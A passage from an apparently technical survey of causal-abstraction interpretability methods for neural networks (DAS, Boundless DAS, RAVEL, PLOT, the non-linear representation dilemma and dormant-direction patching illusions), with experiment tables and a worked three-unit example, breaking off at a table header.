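Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality. The task, taken from psychology, is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). They represented the objects by random vectors and trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons until the networks solved the task perfectly, including on new objects.

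In the natural high-level model, one variable records whether the left pair matches and another records whether the right pair does. For example, the base (A, B, C, C) and the source (E, E, F, G) both have the answer false. If the swap copies only the left variable's value from the source, both pairs in the base count as matching and the answer should become true.

The table gives the best IIA at the first layer for this model and two alternatives, one that stores only the left relation and one that stores only the identity of the first object. Guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

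| Alignment | Both relations | Left relation only | First object's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons | 100% | 90% | 52% |
| DAS, 32 neurons | 99% | 99% | 52% |
| Best group of adjacent neurons | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| Neurons closest to the learned subspace | 73% | 60% | 46% |

These scores are from the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. This is less of a concern than it might be, because 640,000 pairs constrained a rotation matrix with at most 1,024 entries. The neuron baselines are more doubtful, because the search tried only adjacent groups of neurons and missed an assignment that scored 73%. Trying every group of 16 neurons out of 32 would have required about 600 million tests, or nearly 20 years at one second each, whereas DAS took about eight minutes.

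The perfect score also required eight dimensions for each relation, which together fill a 16-neuron layer. With one dimension per relation, IIA was still 88%, and with two it was 97%. By the third layer, IIA fell to chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations.

A subspace that can be used to swap a relation might encode the objects, with later layers computing the relation from them. To test this, Geiger and colleagues froze the left-relation subspace and trained a second rotation inside it to swap the identity of the first object. This rotation scored 51%, so the subspace seems to encode whether the objects are the same, but not which objects they are.

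The same check gave the opposite result for BERT on the inference task with "plants" and "flowers". DAS found two 256-dimensional subspaces at layer 9, one for negation and one for the relation between the differing words, and swaps succeeded 100% of the time. But a second rotation inside the relation's subspace could swap the identity of a single word with 98% accuracy. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Perfect IIA for a variable therefore does not show that the network has computed it at that site.

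### Boundless DAS and the price test in Alpaca

DAS leaves the dimension $k$ to the researcher, who would have to repeat the search for every value she wants to consider. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made it part of the learning. Their method, Boundless DAS, rotates the activation and gives each high-level variable a block of the rotated coordinates whose boundaries can move. During training the boundaries are soft. For a block between $b_1$ and $b_2$, coordinate $i$ takes the following share of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

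$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If the block runs from 0 to 10 and $\beta = 1$, coordinate 5 takes 99% from the source, coordinate 10 takes half and coordinate 12 takes 12%. Because these shares change smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move them. The researchers lower $\beta$ during training until each share is nearly 0 or 1, and round it for the final test.

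Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They instructed it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly.

| What the model stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
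|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits as an interval | 72% | about 60% |

Learned rotations raised IIA over random rotations by 36 to 40 points for the two hypotheses about limit checks, but by only 10 to 12 for the others. IIA can exceed the task accuracy of 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The best sites for the checks were around layer 10 shortly after the price, and later at the final token. Each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

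The two low scores are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, so Alpaca could store the interval at the tokens that state the limits and retrieve it from there. They also point out that a failed search doesn't prove a structure is absent, since the network might represent it in a highly nonlinear way.

The rotation has 16.8 million entries, so a high score could also come from overfitting. To test this, the researchers froze the learned rotations and changed the task. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA for the two-check model was 83% when unrelated text generated by GPT-4 came before the instruction, and also 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In the second case, swaps in the last few layers at the final token worked less well, which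 suggests that those layers hold the answer word itself. IIA was still 71% on prompts that Alpaca normally got wrong.

A control with a randomly initialised LLaMA shows why these tests are needed. The untrained network could not do the task, but Boundless DAS found sites with an IIA of up to 69%, just above the 66% that comes from always giving the more common answer. Boundless DAS could also find subspaces that pushed the network towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These effects vanished in the robustness tests. Geiger and colleagues had also found that IIA on the equality task rose above chance in random networks once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a big enough network has some random structure that the search can exploit.

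### Scoring whether other variables stay put

Alpaca's variables affect a single yes-or-no answer, so a swap could disturb a lot of other information unnoticed. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark that detects such side effects. The benchmark covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. For each of 3,552 cities, it has prompts about country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

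Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". She then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". RAVEL has a score for each requirement. *Cause* is the share of swaps after which a prompt about the target attribute gets the source's value. *Iso* (for isolation) is the share after which prompts about the other attributes keep the base's value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their mean,

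$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A subspace with no influence has a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of 1, while one that carries over everything about the city has a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of about 0. The average is about 50% in both cases, so 50% is the baseline for comparing results.

A perfect score may be impossible because a city's country determines its continent. If a model derives the continent from the country, an intervention can't change Paris's country to Japan and keep its continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. Their benchmark also tests whether a subspace works for new cities and, separately, for new prompts, and it generally uses only facts the model gets right.

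Ordinary DAS can train only on pairs where the answer should change, with no penalty for side effects. Huang and colleagues changed the training objective so that the same subspace must change answers about the continent and preserve answers about the language. This multi-task version of DAS gave the best results of the methods they tried on Llama2-7B, partly because its training objective matches the score.

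Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with a public competition that includes finding causal variables. An entrant submits a location in the network and a *featurizer*, a function that rewrites the activation there in new coordinates. Using pairs of inputs fixed in advance, the organisers swap the features that stand for the variable, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's output changes as the high-level model predicts. The final score comes from a private test set, which for the name-completion task contains names that never appear in the public data.

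The choice of base and source pairs determines which variables the benchmark can distinguish. One task uses questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. A model might store the position of the right option or its letter. If the letters are always A to D in order, the two hypotheses predict the same answers. But if the base uses the letters A to D with its answer second, and the source uses W to Z with its answer last, swapping in the source's position should make the model answer D, whereas swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Z.

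In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, DAS located variables best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. Autoencoders learn their features without supervision about which variable to find, so this result shows the value of supervision as much as a fault in the features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved substantially on the benchmark with nonlinear methods, although nonlinear maps can more easily do part of the computation themselves.

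### Searching for the site

Boundless DAS learns the size of a subspace, but the researcher must still decide where to look for it. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated this choice by training a second transformer. It is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another computation. It selects the token positions where a concept appears and constructs the subspace to swap there. HyperDAS achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time, using Llama3-8B. But a transformer that chooses both where to intervene and what to swap could supply information that the target model lacks. Sun and colleagues designed their method to reduce this risk, which they consider common to all powerful interpretability methods.

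In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) compare the effects of swaps before training any subspace. On a shared set of pairs, they swap each variable in the high-level model and each candidate site in the network, and record how each swap changes the output. If swapping the carry in an addition algorithm changes certain output digits on certain pairs, swapping a site that holds the carry should produce the same changes. The method then matches variables to sites by optimal transport, which moves one distribution of mass onto another while minimizing a weighted sum of the mass moved. The weight for each variable and site is the squared distance between their recorded effects.

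The result is a matrix of weights that connects every variable to every site. The researcher can use it directly to intervene, by swapping the best-matching sites in proportion to their weights, or use it to choose a layer and then run DAS only there. Chang and colleagues tried both on MIB's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. In the table, principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.

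| Method | IIA, answer's position | IIA, answer's letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT alone, on principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |

Using PLOT to choose the layer lowered the score by two points on average but was twenty times as fast. PLOT alone is harder to recommend here, since the mask, which only learns which components to swap, was almost as accurate and four times as fast. For the letter, DAS scored eight or nine points lower than the methods based on principal components, even though it could have learned the subspaces those components span, or come close to them. Its training probably got stuck or overfitted, so a mediocre score from DAS doesn't mean that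 no better subspace exists.

PLOT also casts doubt on the neuron baselines in the hierarchical equality experiment. On a similar network with three layers of 16 neurons, it reached 99.3% by intervening on individual neurons, compared with 99.7% for DAS. PLOT has more freedom than the 2023 neuron swaps because it can combine neurons from different layers and move each one part of the way to its source value, or past it. Still, the 60% and 73% in the original experiment may be low partly because Geiger and colleagues searched few of the possible neuron interventions.

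### Small and large subspaces in 2026

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around the circle. The researchers looked for the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month, each in a subspace of at most eight dimensions at the last token. They ran separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, allowing up to 16 dimensions for hours and sums.

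In all three calendar and clock tasks, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP at layer 18. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swaps of the result began to work. The most informative experiment tested the learned subspaces on swaps not used to train them. The researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the result into an unrelated question about months. If the model adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum, it should answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. It did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. The swap was less reliable for weekdays and hours, but it worked at least 40% of the time.

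Patching in the other direction, from months into sums, made the model output the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model had also computed the right sum for many questions it got wrong. For example, it could not name the month twenty months after October, but patching often revealed the sum of 30. A subspace that merely pushed the model towards the training labels would not be expected to produce these results. The subspace also has only eight dimensions, 0.2% of the residual stream, so the localization claim excludes nearly all of the stream at that site.

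A high IIA can still depend on which input pairs are tested. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested whether models choose a pronoun by recalling the one the text used for that person, repeating the latest pronoun, or following a stereotype about the person's job. Boundless DAS gave the recall mechanism an IIA of 100% in Gemma-2-9B on mixed data, but the best score was 52% on pairs built to separate recall from the other two mechanisms. Trinley and colleagues note that mechanisms can score equally well on mixed data just because they predict the same pronoun.

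Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from different stages of training, for a representation of the carry in written addition. In 1234 + 1152 = 2386, for example, no carry enters the tens column. Swapping in the carry from a source problem whose units digits sum to 16 should change the answer to 2396 and leave the other digits unchanged. Every swap should change the answer, so a site with no effect on the answer would score zero.

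Probes recovered the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Boundless DAS, trained on 1,024 pairs, selected subspaces of 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions in the two versions, just over half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once (1.6%) in the earlier version and eight times (12.5%) in the final one.

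Even if the swaps had worked, using a subspace this large would weaken any claim to have located the carry. A randomly chosen subspace with half of the dimensions transfers, on average, half of the difference between source and base along any given direction. One with eight of 4,096 dimensions would transfer 0.2%. Success with half the stream would therefore show little more than that the carry is somewhere in that layer at that token, which patching the whole state would show without any training. Researchers would also struggle to tell what else the swap had moved. Pîslar and colleagues had the same problem when they could swap the total using 256-dimensional subspaces at layers where GPT-2 had not yet added the numbers.

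The learned size also doesn't measure how many dimensions the carry occupies. The objective that Wu and colleagues give for Boundless DAS contains only the cross-entropy, so it doesn't reward a smaller subspace. The boundaries still shrank in Alpaca, where the swaps kept working, but they stayed wide in Olmo, where the swaps mostly failed. Dalton doesn't conclude that Olmo lacks a carry variable, since the search covered four layers and only linear subspaces, and Olmo may not add column by column as the high-level model assumes.

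## Why the alignment map must be restricted

When a search over linear subspaces fails, as Dalton's search for the carry did, the network may still store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. A researcher could also search over non-linear maps, which the definition of causal abstraction permits because it requires only that matching interventions give matching results. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, given a few mild assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can align any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, so a perfect score would not be evidence of how the network works.

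### How a free map can do the computing

Distributed alignment search rotates an activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Any invertible function $\phi$ can take the place of the rotation:

$$h = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big).$$

Here $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate that comes from the source and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the subspace swap that DAS uses.

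The theorem states that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some choice of $\phi$ at each layer makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The usual rules of the test still apply: inputs and outputs keep their fixed meanings, and every replacement value comes from a run on a real input. The assumptions are:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
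2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

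These assumptions are weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability one.

The addition network shows how the proof works. Suppose the base (2, 3, 4) is number 17 in a list of all inputs and the source (1, 6, 7) is number 42. Let $\phi$ map the base's activation to (17, 17) and the source's activation to (42, 42), so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (42, 17), a pair that no ordinary input produces. $\phi^{-1}$ is not yet defined for this pair, so the researcher can choose which activation it returns. If her hypothesis is that the site holds a + b, the predicted output is 11, and she picks an activation that makes the later layers output 11, such as one very close to the network's activation for (2,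 3, 6). If her hypothesis is b + c, she picks one that makes them output 15. By doing this for every pair, she can make either hypothesis pass every swap.

There are always enough activations to choose from. A small enough change to an activation leaves the network's answer the same, so each answer has a whole region of activations, with far more points than there are swaps. The full commuting condition also requires intermediate variables to match, but this would not exclude such a map, because the coordinates identify the inputs and therefore determine every variable's value. In effect, $\phi$ is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct label for each input and a way of producing each output.

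Once the researcher has chosen a rotation as the alignment map, its inverse is fixed too, so the researcher can't adjust the patched activation separately for each pair. In a layer of 16 neurons, a rotation has 120 adjustable numbers, and the same values have to work for all pairs.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual neurons to variables, the linear one was a learned rotation, and the non-linear one was a reversible residual network, or RevNet. A RevNet layer splits a vector in two and adds to each half a learned non-linear function of the other. Subtracting these functions undoes the layer exactly. Stacking more layers makes the map more complex.

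They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, in which swapping the two relations worked in the first layer but mostly failed in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the swaps worked almost perfectly in all three layers. The linear maps may therefore have failed in the third layer only because a rotation can no longer separate the relations there, and not because the network had already combined them.

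The same method also worked on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA for the two relations in the first layer, where guessing gives about 50%. Simpler maps, including linear ones, improved only gradually as the network learned the task. Random networks violate the fifth assumption, but that assumption matters mainly when a swap changes nothing, such as when the source is the base. In other cases, the map can turn the patched coordinates into an activation that produces the predicted answer, even if the network gets both inputs wrong.

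IIA for one hypothesis, the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even the RevNet. The activations did seem to contain the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it reached more than 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it stayed below 55% even on the training data. It probably lacked the capacity for the enormous lookup table in the proof, so non-linear maps of a practical size can still fail.

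The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The prompts introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps perfectly aligned randomly initialised models of all four sizes with the high-level model.

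The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

These results suggest that linear maps are more trustworthy, but nobody knows for certain which algorithm a trained language model uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small networks to use known algorithms. Let p, q and r each represent whether a pair of objects matches. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. They trained one network to hold the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer and another to hold the second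 formula's intermediate values there, then tested both formulas on both networks. The table gives approximate IIA from that layer onwards. An inert site would score 50%.

| Formula the network was trained to use | Map | IIA, "(p and q) or (q and r)" | IIA, "q and (p or r)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | Non-linear | 100% | nearly 100% |
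| q and (p or r) | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| q and (p or r) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish the formulas. But the experiment favoured linear maps, because training had placed the intermediate values in separate groups of neurons.

### The dilemma and the proposed ways out

A trained network may encode variables in a way that linear maps cannot separate. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length of the vector along that direction. If the same symbol occurs twice, the two vectors are added along the same line and no linear projection can separate them, so a search limited to linear maps would miss a variable that the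 network uses.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but one who allows any map can find any variable she looks for. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Causal abstraction doesn't resolve it, because linearity is an additional assumption about how networks encode information. They advise using linear maps when there is good reason to think this assumption holds for the variable in question. Otherwise, the researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

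Researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off, since a powerful classifier can compute a variable that the network never computes. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported accuracy alongside the probe's complexity. One could similarly report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, that map became simpler as training progressed, as one would expect if the model was learning to represent the variable. But there is no theory of how simple a map must be before its success counts as a finding about the network. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

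Tests of generalization can expose a map that has memorised its training data. In the main name experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, it remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. However, testing on new examples is not always enough. In the equality task, the test objects were new random vectors, and non-linear maps still exceeded 80% accuracy on random networks. A map that has learned to compute "same" or "different" from the activations will also work for objects it has never seen.

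This also makes a random-network baseline useful. If the same search succeeds on an untrained network, success on the trained one is not evidence of a learned mechanism. But the map must be trained as thoroughly on the random network as on the trained one. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest random Pythia model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Anyone who stopped at 5,000 steps would have concluded that the random network could not be aligned.

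More recent studies combine several of these checks. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used DAS to study how language models keep track of statements such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which of the two colours the model gives. In response to Sutter and colleagues, they point out that the map they used is linear, and they count only the effect beyond what random subspaces and a simpler swap achieve. They also tested two predictions that an overfitted map would be unlikely to satisfy. In three families of models, a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a character's belief, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. They also found that one subspace controlled the colour a model reported, and a separate one controlled the conclusion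 it drew from that colour. The transfer is the better evidence that the map itself does not supply the answers, because the subspace worked in contexts that were not in its training data.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, accept the theorem in their reply to it. They still think that a network implements an algorithm whenever some invertible map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. They take the theorem to show that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

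Sutter and colleagues compare their result with an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped onto the computation's states, then implementation is trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between the system's parts, including what would happen under different conditions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even this stronger requirement becomes trivial if the parts can be defined by any invertible function.

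Geiger and colleagues illustrate their position with a circuit for the equality task that stores whether the left pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the right pair matches. The answer is "true" exactly when the two pairs show the same relation, so the two stored values determine the missing one. A researcher can make the right pair count as matching by setting the stored answer to "true" if the left pair matches and to "false" if it doesn't. With this recoding, every intervention on the natural two-relation model has a counterpart in the circuit. Many people would still deny that the circuit computes whether the right pair matches. Geiger and colleagues take this intuition to be about whether the explanation is good. They think the explanation would lack nothing if we only wanted to control this one circuit on a fixed set of inputs.

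Researchers observe only a sample of a network's behaviour, but they usually want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments. We would expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. The same prediction for a network is justified only if the network maps the new objects onto the same internal variable. An alignment map unrelated to how the network works gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues think the need to predict new behaviour partly justifies the focus on linear maps, and they cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task.

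For someone using the method, whether a network "implements" an algorithm matters less than whether the alignment predicts what the network will do on new inputs. Even Geiger and colleagues accept that finding an alignment under an unrestricted map isn't enough to make that prediction. Their reply doesn't offer a rule for choosing the map, and they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and between tasks. They also suggest that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets). RevNets did have trouble learning a map for the identity of the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other hypotheses.

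### How many explanations fit a network that computes XOR

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network to the same high-level model. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable.

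In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, including "(p or q) and not (p and q)" and "(p and not q) or (q and not p)".

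They tried two strategies. The first was to find the part of the network that computes XOR and then interpret it. They listed every possible circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and checked whether each one still computed XOR with everything else deleted. Eighty-five did so without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with one another and with the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

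The other strategy started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as DAS does. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm, after excluding those that a broader alignment already covered. The search considered only sets of neurons, which is stricter than allowing arbitrary rotations, so the ambiguity did not come from an overly flexible change of coordinates.

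As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

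The circuit counts are less worrying than they look, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and a circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. The 159 alignments are more of a problem for claims based on interchange interventions, because they all had perfect IIA. Perfect IIA supports the claim that an algorithm can be aligned with the network, but not that it is the algorithm the network uses. To make the stronger claim, a researcher has to rule out specific alternatives. According to Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation would not be enough, since simplicity did not single out one candidate in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

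### When several abstractions are true

A network can also have several correct explanations, some of which differ only in detail. In the original equality experiment with 32 neurons, the model with both relations and the model with only the left one scored equally well. These models are compatible because the second just leaves out a variable. Likewise, if a value passes through two layers unchanged, a researcher can swap it in either layer, and both locations are correct. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so some of their 159 alignments may be compatible.

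They also acknowledge a more general defence of multiple explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation of a network only has to predict and control its behaviour, it need not be unique. This defence applies only when the alternatives make the same predictions, so it does not cover a + b and b + c, which predict different results for swaps at the same site.

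*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) turns this into a procedure. A researcher starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observational data. At each step, the researcher chooses an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, performs it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the correct model was among the original candidates, all those that remain also agree with it on these interventions, so the researcher can use any of them to predict the results.

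The researchers tested the method on image classifiers trained on coloured digits, where the ink colour was linked to the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images, but they disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time when the researchers changed a single digit. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The guarantee fails if the correct model is missing from the initial set. In one experiment, the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and certificates covering interventions on that unit could be wrong without any sign of it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

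Linear maps avoid the failure the theorem describes, because a rotation cannot store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. But Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task, and they suggest that even these maps may partly learn the task. A linear swap can also create an activation that no ordinary input produces, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such an activation can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. It is therefore an open question whether linearity is a strong enough restriction to keep gradient descent from finding a misleading alignment, even among single directions.

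## How patching one direction can activate an unused pathway

A search limited to a single direction can still find a misleading alignment, and Makelov and colleagues used algebra to show why. A swap along a direction can change the output only if the source and base activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. A direction that carries a variable through the network meets both conditions. The sum of two unrelated directions can also meet them if the activations differ along the first but not the second, and later layers respond to the second but not the first.

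### Disconnected and dormant directions

Let $N(x)$ be the network's output on an input $x$, and let $N_{U\leftarrow u}(x)$ be its output when a researcher sets the activation's projection on a subspace $U$ to $u$ and leaves the rest alone. Let $u_y$ be the value of that projection in an ordinary run on another input $y$. Makelov and colleagues define two kinds of subspace:

- $U$ is *causally disconnected* if $N_{U\leftarrow u}(x) = N(x)$ for every $x$ and every $u$ in $U$.
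- $U$ is *dormant* if $N_{U\leftarrow u_y}(x) \approx N(x)$ for nearly all pairs of inputs from the task, but some other value of $u$ changes the output substantially.

The weights alone can show that a subspace is disconnected, as with the nullspace of $W_{out}$, but whether a direction is dormant also depends on the inputs. A direction could be dormant on sentences about people giving each other things and active on computer code, so a claim that it is dormant has to specify a dataset. The formal definition of a disconnected subspace doesn't require activations to vary along it, but a disconnected direction can produce the effect below only if activations vary along that direction.

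Take a disconnected direction $v_{\text{disc}}$ and a dormant direction $v_{\text{dorm}}$ at right angles to it, and form their normalised sum

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}).$$

For a single direction, the subspace swap is $h = h_b + \big(v^{\top}(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v$. Let $\delta = v_{\text{disc}}^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$ be the difference between the two runs along the disconnected direction. Along the dormant direction the difference is close to zero, so $v^{\top}(h_s-h_b) = \delta/\sqrt2$ and

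$$h = h_b + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\,v = h_b + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{disc}} + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

The middle term does not affect later layers. The last term moves the activation along the dormant direction, although the two runs did not differ along that direction. In an MLP layer, this shift changes the layer's output by $\tfrac{\delta}{2}W_{out}v_{\text{dorm}}$.

This is possible because the swap uses $v$ twice, first to measure how far the two runs differ and then to write that difference into the base run. The runs differ along the disconnected part of $v$, and writing that difference along the dormant part changes the output. Swapping either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping the whole plane that contains both doesn't either, because the swap then measures and writes each direction separately. Swapping a single direction can therefore change the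 output even when swapping a larger subspace that contains it does not.

The two parts of $v$ can have different weights. For $v = v_{\text{disc}}\cos\alpha + v_{\text{dorm}}\sin\alpha$, the movement along the dormant direction is $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards a stronger effect through this route will therefore tend towards an equal mixture. Adding directions along which the activations hardly differ gives a larger subspace, and swapping it has the same effect.

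### A network with three hidden units

The smallest example that Makelov and colleagues give is a network that copies a number from its input to its output. Its input weights are $w_1 = (1, 0, 1)$ and its output weights are $w_2 = (0, 2, 1)$, so an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and the output

$$0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x.$$

The first unit receives the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries the signal.

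Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ is $4/\sqrt2$. Multiplying this component by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to the base hidden state gives the patched hidden state (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2\times2 + 1\times1 = 5$.

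| What the swap takes from the source | Hidden state | Output |
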